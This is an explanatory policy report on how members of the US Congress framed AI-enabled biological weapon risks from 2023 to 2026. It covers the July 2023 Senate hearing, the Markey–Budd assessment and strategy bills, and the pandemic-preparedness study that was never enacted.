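By combining the dangers, Blumenthal also confused their timing, applying a forecast about people misusing AI to AI acting alone. He said that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away" and that the witnesses had described it in terms of viruses and toxic chemicals. In reply, Amodei kept his estimate of two to three years for biological risks and said that truly autonomous systems would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio thought the wait could be a few years or a couple of decades.

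Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed a federal program to evaluate advanced AI. PYMNTS reported that a 2025 memo from their offices listed "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" as separate examples of what the program would study.

### The power of the companies

Hawley responded to Blumenthal's fears by saying that "the true nightmare" would be AI controlled by "one or two or three corporations" that were in effect governments themselves. His priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security, and he did not mention biology during the hearing.

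Senator Josh Hawley wanted to give people the right to sue AI companies. A few weeks earlier, he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to deny those companies the protection of Section 230, which shields social media companies from many lawsuits. Lawsuits were a natural subject for the Judiciary Committee and did not require a new agency. Blumenthal also favored them because he feared that the industry would capture any agency set up to regulate it.

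Lawsuits are less suited to dealing with biological weapons than with privacy violations or fraud. Victims would have to show that a particular model had helped the attacker, and few companies could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Fear of being sued might still make a developer more careful.

Limiting corporate power also conflicts with limiting access to dangerous models. If only a few licensed companies may offer the best AI, those companies gain power. Open-weight models spread that power, but anyone can misuse them. Hawley, who did not simply favor openness, had joined Blumenthal in writing to Meta about LLaMA, a model it had released. Amodei told him that many large open models came from companies able to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so opposing these releases did not necessarily mean siding with big companies against small ones.

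By 2025 Hawley was focused much more on catastrophe. He and Blumenthal defended their proposal to evaluate AI by arguing that the government should plan for extreme scenarios, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### What senators asked on July 25, 2023

Amodei warned about biological attacks in his opening statement. When the witnesses had finished, Blumenthal first asked them about the 2024 election, saying that nothing focuses the attention of Congress better than an election.

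The senators asked about 20 subjects in a little over two hours, if each follow-up counts as part of the question that prompted it. Two of those subjects involved biology.

| Senator | Subjects | Total | Involving biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Elections; right to sue; superhuman AI; foreign competitors; shutting systems down; incident reports; qualifications of testers; open-weight models | 8 | 2 |
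| Hawley | Corporate control; chips and Taiwan; overseas labor; priorities for Congress; payment for personal data | 5 | 0 |
| Klobuchar | Fake election material; scams; rights over voice and image; researchers' access to data | 4 | 0 |
| Blackburn | Privacy; self-regulation; musicians and other artists | 3 | 0 |
| Ossoff | None | 0 | 0 |

The two questions were only loosely about biological weapons. One was Blumenthal's question about defenses against superhuman AI, which mainly concerned loss of control. The other was whether the law should set qualifications for testers, with Anthropic's biology work as the example. No senator asked Amodei what results supported his forecast or how he had arrived at a timeframe of two to three years, though Blumenthal had discussed the testing with him privately.

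Members also raised other subjects, many of them closer to voters' lives. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about criminals who use AI to imitate a granddaughter's voice and ask for money. Hawley devoted a whole round of questions to Google's stake in Anthropic and its possible consequences. In another round, he asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of chips, and about Kenyan workers who had screened disturbing text for OpenAI for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered her a song by a woman.

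Jon Ossoff, who had pressed Sam Altman in May for examples of dangerous abilities, attended but did not speak. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks for written questions, but the contents page of the Senate Judiciary Committee's published record lists none. Besides the senators' and witnesses' statements, it lists only a newspaper article about the Kenyan workers.

The witnesses talked about biology more than the senators did. Amodei returned to it when asked about incident reports, open-weight models and priorities for Congress. After the last of these answers, in which he named the years 2025 and 2026, Hawley thanked the witnesses and asked whether AI companies should pay people for their data.

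This count measures how senators used their time, which is not quite the same as how seriously they took the danger. Rules on testing, incident reports and open-weight models would apply to biology even when nobody mentioned it. But a reader who knew the hearing only from quotations could easily get the wrong impression of what it covered. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quotes the warnings about viruses and extinction at length and covers the other subjects in one sentence.

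The September hearing was different. Hassan's first question was about biological and chemical weapons, but she also asked about fentanyl, drones and quantum sensors.

### Members who doubted the threat or the remedy

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected to broad regulation of AI. In June 2023 he said "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area" (Nextgov, *Congress 'doesn't know what the hell it's doing' in AI regulation*, 2023). That September he warned against letting fear lead to a "new regulatory superstructure" that would hold back new products and help China (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*). He preferred narrow laws against harms that were already happening, such as a bill on deepfake pornography (Senate Commerce Committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big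 Tech Takeover of AI*).

Cruz and Romney both doubted Congress's competence, but Romney concluded that it should hand the problem to experts and Cruz that it should be wary of regulating. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, disliked Romney's solution. He told the September hearing that the idea of bureaucratic flexibility "makes the hair on the back of my neck stand up". He wanted Congress to agree first on what responsible AI meant.

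Some of the most detailed objections came from Democrats. In August 2024, eight House Democrats from California opposed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. They called it "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Zoe Lofgren, who led the group, had already complained in a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the bill largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and job losses. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29.

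Eshoo was one of the eight, although she had sponsored the House bill on AI and biosecurity. In another letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) agreed that the country had to address the risk of AI models creating biological weapons. But they wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make a weapon, because people in California could still get a restricted model from another state over the internet. They also thought there was too little evidence for such a restrictive law and objected that it concentrated on "speculative misuse".

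Eshoo's position had changed less than it might seem. In 2022 she had urged the White House to act against the "unsafe release" of Stable Diffusion, an open image-generating model that people had already misused, and had suggested export controls (Vote Smart). Her biosecurity bill called for an assessment of a danger that had not yet appeared, and SB 1047 would have regulated developers before it did. She seems to have wanted stronger evidence for stronger measures, though she had clearly become less willing to restrict open models.

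The eight Democrats, like Amodei, thought that methods for testing AI were at an early stage. Amodei still wanted mandatory tests, but the Democrats concluded that a law relying on such tests was premature.

Other members were undecided. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In June 2024 he said that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data" on how to stop AI from giving instructions for chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

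### Did party predict the framing?

How members described the threat had little to do with party. The House bill on risk assessment had three Democratic and two Republican sponsors. In 2024, five Democrats and five Republicans led a letter asking the White House for strong guidance on synthetic DNA, according to Congresswoman Brownley's office (*Brownley Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*). This continued in 2026, when Klobuchar, who had asked nothing about biology in July 2023, introduced a biosecurity bill with Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

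Joint sponsorship can exaggerate agreement between the parties, because sponsors often look for a partner in the other party. The doubters are better evidence of whether views split by party. They also came from both parties, though their reasons differed more by party. Cruz, a Republican, objected to federal power and burdens on entrepreneurs, while Lofgren, a Democrat, wanted more attention to discrimination, workers and the environment.

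Members' descriptions of the threat tended to reflect their committee work. Markey and Budd sat on the health committee and proposed giving work to health officials. Hassan and Romney led a subcommittee on emerging threats and talked about terrorists. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, and her main objection to SB 1047 was that the technical standards it relied on did not yet exist.

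Senators Blumenthal and Hawley focused on different concerns, although they led the same Judiciary subcommittee, both belonged to the Homeland Security committee, and both had been state attorneys general. After hearing the same testimony on July 25, Blumenthal spoke about a virus that AI might make by itself, and Hawley spoke about Google.

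## Bills to assess the risk and plan for it: the Markey–Budd proposals

Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd proposed two bills in July 2023. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (S. 2399) would have required ASPR, which handles emergency preparedness within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to examine whether people could use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. The Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act (S. 2346) would have required the Secretary of HHS to plan for the misuse of AI.

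A good strategy depends on a good risk assessment. The government can stock existing vaccines and medicines if AI mainly helps people make known pathogens, but detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines quickly matter more if it helps them design new ones. Neither bill referred to the other, and only the strategy had a deadline, so if Congress had passed both on the same day, HHS might have had to deliver the strategy before ASPR had assessed the risk.

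### The assessment bill

ASPR's head, the Assistant Secretary, already had a duty called "threat awareness" under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. This duty involves working with health, intelligence, homeland security and defense officials to keep a current assessment of national security threats that could cause a public health emergency. S. 2399 would have added AI to this work. ASPR could probably have studied AI without a new law, but the bill would have required it to.

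The bill's central provision would have required ASPR to "conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" to address whether people could use advances in AI, intentionally or unintentionally, to develop "novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons, or chemical weapons". The word "unintentionally" meant this covered accidents as well as attacks. It was unclear whether "novel" described everything in the list or only the pathogens. If it described everything, ASPR could have left out known viruses, including the extinct ones that Tom Inglesby asked Congress that November to treat as a priority. Otherwise, the assessment would have covered both old and new threats.

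Markey and Budd named large language models and "open-source" models only as examples of AI, so ASPR could also have studied biological design tools.

The question of "whether" AI can be used to develop a weapon is also easy to answer, because one plausible example would justify a yes. Congress needed to know how much AI added to what people could already do. The term "risk assessments" implies some estimate of likelihood and harm, but the bill did not require ASPR to compare AI with the internet or any other source.

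The bill let ASPR decide what to do with the results. ASPR's activities "may include" monitoring biological risks that could cause sudden, extraordinary loss of life and lasting damage to governments or economies. They "may" also include putting a summary of the assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, the government's overall plan for health emergencies. ASPR could therefore have complied without showing Congress its assessment. Some descriptions overstated the bill's requirements. Akin Gump, a law firm, wrote in *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) that ASPR would have to issue a report. AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI policy documents, lists the summary as a requirement. The Congressional Research Service more accurately described inclusion in the national strategy as an example of what ASPR might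 do.

Even if ASPR had chosen to include a summary, Congress might have waited until 2026 for it, when the first National Health Security Strategy after the bill's introduction was due. The U.S. Code requires a new strategy every four years, starting in 2018. HHS can revise the strategy in between, but it has no fixed date for doing so.

ASPR's *National Health Security Strategy* for 2023 to 2026 already warns in one sentence that people could use AI and machine learning to develop new biological weapons that are harder to detect. It does not estimate how likely this is or identify the kinds of AI involved. An assessment could have supported the warning or given ASPR a reason to change it.

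### Two drafts and a wrong number

Each sponsor posted a slightly different draft of the assessment bill on his website. Budd's draft has an ungrammatical official title ("To require the Assistant Secretary ... shall conduct") and puts the new duty under the heading "Regular assessment of emerging risks". Markey's draft corrects the grammar and changes the heading to "Assessment of emerging risks of artificial intelligence". The provisions below the headings are identical, and despite the word "regular" in Budd's heading, neither draft specifies how often ASPR would have to repeat the assessment.

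The title of S. 2399, as the American Institute of Physics records it, matches Markey's draft. The House version has the wording of Budd's.

Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the assessment bill in the House with Dan Crenshaw on July 18, 2023, as H.R. 4704, according to the official House text. Bill trackers also give that number, but Akin Gump listed the bill as H.R. 4702. H.R. 4702 is the *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023), a separate bill that Eshoo introduced the same day and that would have led to binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

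### The strategy bill

S. 2346 was more specific. The official text, the U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023), would have given the Secretary of HHS 180 days from enactment to send Congress a strategy. The Secretary would have had to consult people who understood AI and developers of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs for use in an emergency. The strategy had to contain five things:

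- a framework for preparing for and responding to misuse of AI that threatened the nation's health security;
- the Secretary's own duties and goals, with ways to measure success;
- the gaps in public health capabilities that stood in the way of those goals;
- plans for closing the gaps;
- plans for reducing the risks from misuse of AI.

The last item had to cover at least the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. The Secretary could add other risks. Chemical weapons were not on the minimum list, so the Secretary could have left them out, although Senator Budd's office had described the bill as particularly concerned with "biological or chemical weapons".

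The bill was also narrower than S. 2399 because it focused on misuse. A strategy written under it would not have had to cover accidents or Senator Richard Blumenthal's fear that an AI system could make a virus on its own.

The measures of success were the most useful part for Congress, because members could have used them to question officials later. But HHS would have chosen both the goals and the measures, and the bill did not require a progress report or an updated strategy. The Secretary would have had to share the strategy with the committees in a way that did not compromise national security, so HHS could have kept sensitive parts secret. The bill did not require HHS to publish anything.

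S. 2346 would also have amended the Public Health Service Act, the main federal public health law. The act already requires the head of ASPR to coordinate policy on federal responses to public health emergencies and on responses under the national plan for cybersecurity incidents. The bill would have added responses covered by the new AI strategy. This duty would have continued after HHS delivered the strategy, but its effect would have depended on what the strategy covered. It might have made little difference in an ordinary outbreak, since ASPR would coordinate the medical response whether or not AI had helped create the pathogen.

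| | Assessment bill (S. 2399) | Strategy bill (S. 2346) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | ASPR | Secretary of HHS |
| Deadline | None | 180 days after enactment |
| Causes covered | Intentional and unintentional | Misuse |
| Chemical weapons | Included | Only if the Secretary adds them |
| Report to Congress | Optional summary | Required strategy |
| Later updates | No set interval | None required |
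| New money | None | None |
| Duties on AI developers | None | None |

### What ASPR could have learned about a closed model

Both bills applied to the government, as AGORA's *S. 2346 (Public Health Response to AI)* (2023) notes about the strategy bill. Neither required AI companies to test their models, report results or answer questions. The bills also authorized no spending, so officials would have had to do the work with existing budgets.

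If Congress had passed S. 2399, ASPR might have wanted to know how much a closed model, one available only through its developer's own service, would help someone make a known pathogen. ASPR could have started with what the developer had published. Anthropic had described its tests and conclusions but had not published the scores.

ASPR staff could also have opened an account and questioned the model. But if the model refused to answer, they would have learned about its safeguards and not its underlying capabilities. RAND had this problem with one of the models in its experiment on attack planning.

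ASPR would have needed a way around the model's safeguards, or a version without them, to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. Only the company could provide that version, and the bill gave ASPR no power to demand it or the company's earlier test results. ASPR might also have known nothing about a model still in development. The officials it already worked with on threats might have known which groups wanted biological weapons, but ASPR could not have worked out from that how much a particular model would help those groups.

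Measuring uplift would have been harder still, because ASPR would have had to find money for a laboratory and persuade companies to switch off their models' safety filters to run a trial like the one in Boston in 2025.

Open-weight models would have been much easier to study, because ASPR could have downloaded one, removed its safeguards and tested it without asking anyone. ASPR would have had better evidence about open models than about closed ones, which included the most capable models of the time. An assessment based on that evidence could have made open models look like the main danger only because the government knew more about them.

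Companies might have helped voluntarily, as Anthropic had by briefing some government officials. But a company that can choose which results to share can strongly influence an assessment that Congress may use to decide whether to regulate the company.

### Is it better to study first?

In July 2023 there were good reasons to begin with a study. Nobody had yet published a controlled experiment on uplift, and the most precise forecast came from the head of an AI company that had not released its test scores. An assessment by health officials would at least have come from people who did not sell AI systems. A study would also have cost much less than a licensing system, and Congress could easily have changed its approach afterwards.

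The choice of remedy also depended on facts that Congress did not have. If beginners could already get dangerous help from chatbots, chatbot safeguards would be urgent. If the main obstacle was obtaining genetic material, as some witnesses thought, checks on DNA orders would do more. Some of this uncertainty remained in November 2026, when the Congressional Research Service noted that biological designs from AI might not work and listed new legislation and continued oversight of existing policies as options for Congress.

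In the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), Markey said the strategy bill would make sure officials and experts understood the risks and were "ready to act". He wanted Congress to combine it with strong federal investment in research, which the bill did not include.

The main argument against studying the risk first is the delay. If Congress had enacted both bills on the last day of 2023, HHS's strategy would have been due by the end of June 2024. ASPR's summary might not have appeared until the National Health Security Strategy of 2026, around the end of the period in which Amodei expected AI to become dangerous. If the assessment had then shown a need to regulate developers, Congress would still have had to write and pass a law.

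A study can also let members respond to a frightening subject without confronting anyone who would object. Under S. 2399, ASPR could have found a severe danger and had no power over the model that caused it, and Congress would have had no duty to consider a remedy. Inglesby's proposal, made four months later, was better in this respect. He also wanted ASPR to do the work, but he asked for a rapid report on whether Congress needed to pass new laws.

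Congress can study a problem and act on it at the same time. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar later introduced a bill that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and would also direct a government-wide assessment of biosecurity powers, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* by AEI, a Washington research organization. This approach suits measures that would be useful however much AI adds to the danger. It is harder to apply to rules for AI models, because legislators must first decide which abilities are dangerous.

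Starting with a study was reasonable in 2023, but S. 2399 provided for a weak one. A deadline, a compulsory report and access to companies' test results would have made the assessment much more useful without restricting the release of any model. By 2025 the case for study alone was weaker, because much better experiments existed and AI companies were strengthening their safeguards as a precaution. Congress enacted neither bill, so study did not take the place of regulation.

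### The strategy bill returns in 2025

The House assessment bill made no progress after it reached the health subcommittee on July 21, 2023, according to LegiScan. Both Senate bills went to the Senate health committee, and all three bills expired when the 118th Congress ended. The committee did approve a National Academies study of the subject as part of *S. 2333* (2023), the Senate bill to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act.

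Budd and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill on February 10, 2025, as S. 501. The new text, the U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025), repeats the provisions of S. 2346 word for word, including the 180-day deadline and the minimum list of threats. Like the earlier bill, it provides no funding and places no duties on developers.

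The evidence they cited had also changed little. Budd's office again relied on the paper about toxic chemicals and the classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It said the exercise had found that chatbots could help people without laboratory training develop dangerous viruses, though the students had only asked the chatbots questions. The office did not mention the controlled experiments by RAND and OpenAI, which had found no clear benefit from 2023 models.

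The office added one example, a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese app DeepSeek had given instructions for a biological attack. The report suggests that the app's safeguards were poor, but it does not show that the instructions would have worked or were better than what a person could find online.

S. 501 does not seem to have moved since. PolicySoup's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025) lists it as still in committee, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB501* (2025) lists no companion bill in the House. In November, the Congressional Research Service gave examples of current bills on AI and biology but did not include S. 501. The bill will die in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

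The assessment bill does not seem to have returned, though other members have proposed related work:

- **Terrorism:** A House committee voted 21 to 0 to report a bill on the risk of terrorists using generative AI, according to PolicySoup's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025).
- **Outbreaks:** In June 2025 Crenshaw, who had cosponsored the House assessment bill, proposed adding plans for early warning and for tracing the source of outbreaks to the National Health Security Strategy, according to congress.wiki (2025).
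- **Engineered biology:** The Congressional Research Service cites S. 4363 as an example of a bill that would have the next federal biodefense threat assessment examine the risks of engineering biology.

ASPR can still assess the risks of AI on its own initiative. In its strategic plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2029, ASPR promises to assess new and emerging threats regularly, so that it can decide which vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures to invest in. The plan mentions AI only as a technology that ASPR should use more, including to improve its threat assessments, and does not name it as a threat.

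## The AI study in the pandemic preparedness bill that was never enacted

The Senate health committee, HELP, took no action on the Markey–Budd bills, but in July 2023 it approved a different study of AI as part of S. 2333, its bill to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA). Under section 407, HHS would have commissioned the study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit that advises the government. HHS would later have had to tell Congress what it had done about the risks.

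The bill never became law because members disagreed about drug shortages, spending and the government's response to COVID-19. AI had almost nothing to do with its failure. In December 2024, congressional leaders agreed on a renewal without the AI section, but that failed too.

### Why the renewal seemed the right vehicle

PAHPA already governed the officials whom Edward Markey and Ted Budd wanted to work on AI. Their assessment bill would have let ASPR summarize its findings in the National Health Security Strategy, and the PAHPA renewal would have updated the requirements for that strategy. The renewal also had a title on biosecurity that covered laboratory accidents, research on dangerous pathogens and, in section 405, gene synthesis, so a study of AI fitted in easily.

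The law was also due to expire on September 30, 2023. Early that year, supporters argued that Congress had to renew it because COVID-19 had exposed gaps in the country's defenses. S. 2333 had influential sponsors: Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who chaired HELP; Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, its senior Republican; Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat; and Mitt Romney.

However, the law's authorization had lapsed several times before, according to Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics*. Congress could keep funding ASPR and the national stockpile of emergency medicines after a lapse, so members who disliked the bill could let the deadline pass.

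### What section 407 would have required

The U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023) would have given HHS 45 days from enactment to seek a contract with the National Academies for a study of how the "current or prospective use or misuse" of AI might endanger health security, including any risks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Academies would also have described which agencies were responsible for finding and reducing these dangers, summarized what the government was already doing, identified gaps and recommended improvements.

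The assignment was broad. The word "use" would have let the Academies consider accidents as well as attacks, and "prospective" would have let them include models that did not yet exist. Section 407 also avoided a problem in the Markey–Budd assessment bill, where the word "novel" might have let ASPR leave out known viruses.

The section specifically mentioned "open-source artificial intelligence models, such as large language models". This wording is odd because the best-known language models of 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude, were closed. The study could still have covered closed models, since the text listed open ones as just one thing to include. It could also have covered biological design tools, which the section did not mention.

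But the Academies would have had the same difficulty with closed models as ASPR under the assessment bill, because Section 407 did not require companies to hand over test results or provide versions of their models without safeguards. It also did not require the Academies to compare AI with other sources of information, so they could have met every requirement without estimating uplift.

The section also did not specify an amount of funding for the study. Section 404, in the same title, would have authorized $52 million a year for regional laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Without a similar provision, HHS would probably have had to pay for the AI study from its existing budget.

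The Academies would have had two years from the contract date to send their report to HELP and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. HHS would then have had one year to tell the same committees what it had done to "mitigate and monitor" the risks from misuse of AI. This second report was the most useful part of section 407, because neither Markey–Budd bill would have required HHS to report back to Congress on its actions.

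Even so, HHS could have complied by reporting that it had done very little, and it would not have had to explain why it had rejected a recommendation on AI. Section 403, on oversight of research on dangerous pathogens, was stricter. It would have required the President to tell Congress about any obstacles to carrying out an advisory board's recommendations and any disagreement with them.

The Senate HELP Committee replaced the entire text of S. 2333 before Sanders reported it to the Senate on September 6, but the wording of section 407 did not change. The section took up about two pages of a bill more than 100 pages long. The committee's summary of the bill, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*, describes section 407 in one sentence and omits the follow-up report by HHS. The unchanged wording suggests that the study was uncontroversial, though it may also mean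 that few senators paid much attention to the study.

### How it compared with the Markey–Budd bills

| | Section 407 | Assessment bill (S. 2399) | Strategy bill (S. 2346) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | National Academies | ASPR | Secretary of HHS |
| Minimum range of threats | CBRN | Biological and chemical | Biological |
| First report due, if enacted September 30, 2023 | About November 14, 2025 | None required | March 28, 2024 |
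| Report on action taken | About November 14, 2026 | None required | None required |
| Lasting change to health law | None | New duty for ASPR | New duty for ASPR |

Under the Markey–Budd bills, health officials would have examined the danger or planned for it themselves. Section 407 would have assigned the study to the Academies, which could criticize HHS more freely as outsiders and would have had to identify gaps in the department's powers and abilities. An outside study also takes longer to arrange, and the strategy bill would have produced a plan about 20 months before the Academies' report was due.

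Section 407 would have created a single study, while both Markey–Budd bills would have given ASPR continuing responsibilities. AI was improving so quickly that a single study could soon be out of date.

The three proposals could have worked well together. HHS could have written an early plan and revised it after the Academies reported, and ASPR could then have kept the assessment current. But S. 2333 included only the study, and section 407 would not have required HHS to prepare a plan while the Academies conducted it.

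### Would the study have come in time?

If the President had signed the bill on September 30, 2023, HHS would have had until November 14, 2023 to seek a contract. If HHS had signed one that day, the Academies' report would have been due by November 14, 2025 and the HHS report by November 14, 2026.

Dario Amodei's two-to-three-year warning covered the period from late July 2025 to late July 2026. The Academies' report would have been due almost four months into that period, leaving Congress about eight months to pass a law before the period ended. HHS would not have had to describe its own response until almost four months after the period ended.

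Even these dates are optimistic. The Senate HELP Committee sent the bill to the full Senate only 24 days before PAHPA expired, and the two chambers still had to agree on a text. HHS only had to "seek" a contract with the National Academies within 45 days, so slow negotiations would have delayed both reports. The Academies could have finished early, but section 407 did not require an interim report.

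An interim report would have been valuable because the evidence on uplift changed so much over those two years. A study due in November 2025 could have used the newer results, but Congress would have had to wait until then for its advice.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 partly substituted for section 407. It directed the Defense Department to commission a National Academies study of how AI could increase biological risks. The Academies published the study in March 2025, about eight months before the earliest deadline under section 407. Section 407 would also have required HHS to tell the health committees how it had responded, but the order did not.

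### The votes of July 2023

HELP approved S. 2333 by 17 votes to 3 on July 20, according to AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals. The three votes against came from Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky, Mike Braun of Indiana and Tommy Tuberville of Alabama. A fourth Republican, Markwayne Mullin of Oklahoma, voted "present".

The senators voted on the whole bill, so the result is little evidence of their views on AI. Much of the discussion at the markup concerned Paul's proposal to ban federal funding in China for gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The committee rejected that proposal but accepted two amendments from Budd, one with Maggie Hassan on managing the national stockpile and another with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, on preparing for new pathogens. Neither amendment concerned AI, and section 407 had been in the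 bill since its introduction on July 18.

The House split its renewal into two bills, H.R. 4420 and H.R. 4421, the second of which dealt with ASPR's programs. An Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved H.R. 4421 by 17 to 11 on July 13, and the full committee approved it by 28 to 23 on July 19, according to Congress Docket's *Preparing for All Hazards and Pathogens Reauthorization Act* (2023). Both bills passed the full committee along party lines. Republicans rejected an alternative from Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and physician.

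Neither House bill appears to have included a study of AI. The Congressional Research Service's summary of H.R. 4421 mentions emergency programs, hospital preparedness and volunteer health workers, but not AI. AAMC's account of the markup and *PAHPA legislation moves forward in Senate and House*, published on Bio.News by the biotechnology industry's trade association, don't mention it either. None of these accounts is detailed enough to rule out a minor provision. The separate assessment bill by Anna Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw did not reach the health subcommittee until two days after the full committee voted on the renewal.

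If the House bills had no such study, section 407 would have had to survive negotiations between the chambers. House negotiators would have had little reason to insist on a provision their own committee had not written, but a study with no budget and no duties for companies would have been easy for them to accept.

The party-line votes in the House were a more immediate problem. H.R. 4421 had won only about 55 percent of the committee's votes, well short of the two-thirds needed to pass the House under suspension of the rules. Without Democratic support, Republican leaders would have needed nearly all of their own members, so a small group of Republicans could have blocked the bill.

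S. 2333 had much more support in committee, but any of its three opponents could have objected to a quick vote in the full Senate.

### Drug shortages, money and COVID-19

House Democrats and Republicans disagreed about whether the renewal should address drug shortages. Democrats wanted to expand the powers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, insisted on dealing with shortages separately, Axios reported.

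To address shortages, the Senate bill would have required drug manufacturers to warn the FDA when rising demand or an export restriction was likely to leave them unable to supply a medicine, and to provide more information about where their ingredients came from. The biotechnology trade association welcomed the House bills' omission of what it called burdensome policies on shortages. The House and Senate therefore had to settle a dispute about drug regulation before they could order a study of AI.

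Money was another obstacle. The original text of S. 2333 would have raised the recommended budget for the main federal grants for state and local emergency preparedness from $685 million to $735 million a year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs those grants, and the House committee adopted an amendment by Jeff Duncan, a South Carolina Republican, to keep the recommended budgets for CDC programs at existing levels. Some conservative Republicans wanted cuts.

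Chip Roy, a Texas Republican in the conservative House Freedom Caucus, led this last group. In August 2023 he and other members urged Speaker Kevin McCarthy not to bring a renewal to the floor unless it cut funding, set up a commission on vaccine liability and made certain COVID-19 data more transparent. Later that year Roy said he worried that a large spending bill could give the federal government more power to promote vaccines.

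The Senate bill would have given people more time to seek compensation for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and ordered a study of the economic and health effects of measures against the disease. These provisions were an attempt to address arguments about the pandemic, but they did not go as far as Roy's demands. By late 2023, a lobbyist who supported renewal told Axios that House Republicans had barely taken part in negotiations, probably because of the Freedom Caucus and uncertainty about their own votes.

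None of these disputes concerned AI. Attaching the study to PAHPA had helped it get through committee, which neither Markey–Budd bill did. But it also meant that someone with no opinion about AI could block the study by opposing the rest of the bill.

### The lapse and the stopgaps

After PAHPA expired, more than 100 organizations, led by Tom Inglesby's Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, urged congressional leaders to pass a five-year renewal by the end of the year. Congress instead kept many of the act's programs going through short-term spending laws, passed in place of a full budget.

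Some powers under the law needed extensions as well as money. Axios reported in *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* in October 2024 that Congress had repeatedly extended certain authorities for responding to disasters, along with exemptions from freedom of information and antitrust law. These extensions made a full renewal less urgent and left policy changes on hold.

This arrangement worked far better for existing programs than for new proposals. ASPR already had staff and a budget, so Congress could keep it running by continuing what it had done the year before. The AI study had not started, and extending PAHPA did not require HHS to commission it. Congress would have had to put that requirement in another law.

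In October 2024, House Republicans and Democrats were still divided over drug shortages, and Axios expected conservatives such as Roy to keep resisting the bill. Supporters' best remaining hope was to pass it as part of a large health package between the November election and the end of the 118th Congress.

### The health package of December 2024

Congressional leaders produced such a package on December 17, 2024, as part of a bill to fund the government until March 14, 2025. LegiList's *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2025* identifies the bill as H.R. 10445. The bill included a renewal of PAHPA, but its table of contents, published by the U.S. Congress (2024), lists no section on AI.

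The negotiators had cut the Senate's renewal bill, S. 2333. It had 49 sections after its opening one, while the December version had 31. Only two of its seven biosecurity sections, the one on regional laboratories and the one limiting research in certain foreign countries, have clear counterparts in the new text. The December version also omitted the title on drug shortages, the AI study and the separate section on gene synthesis.

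The independent study no longer had its own section, though a sentence about AI might still have appeared elsewhere, for instance in the section on the National Health Security Strategy. The negotiators evidently did not object in general to asking the National Academies for help, because they kept a study of whether prizes could encourage drug development.

They may have dropped the AI study in section 407 because they thought the study Biden had already ordered made it unnecessary, because few members would fight for it, or because the House had never approved anything similar. They dropped it before the package itself ran into trouble.

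The rest of the bill covered subjects as varied as disaster relief, Medicaid, hotel fees, concert tickets, music tourism and the site of a football stadium in Washington. It also included another measure related to AI, the Take It Down Act, which concerned intimate images shared without consent, including realistic fakes.

The health policy consulting firm McDermott+ (2024) reported that Republican support for the package collapsed within days. Members of President-elect Trump's transition team had objected to its size and scope, and Congress removed the PAHPA renewal along with many other provisions, according to Murphy's *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (2026). Neither account suggests that the pandemic provisions were the main target.

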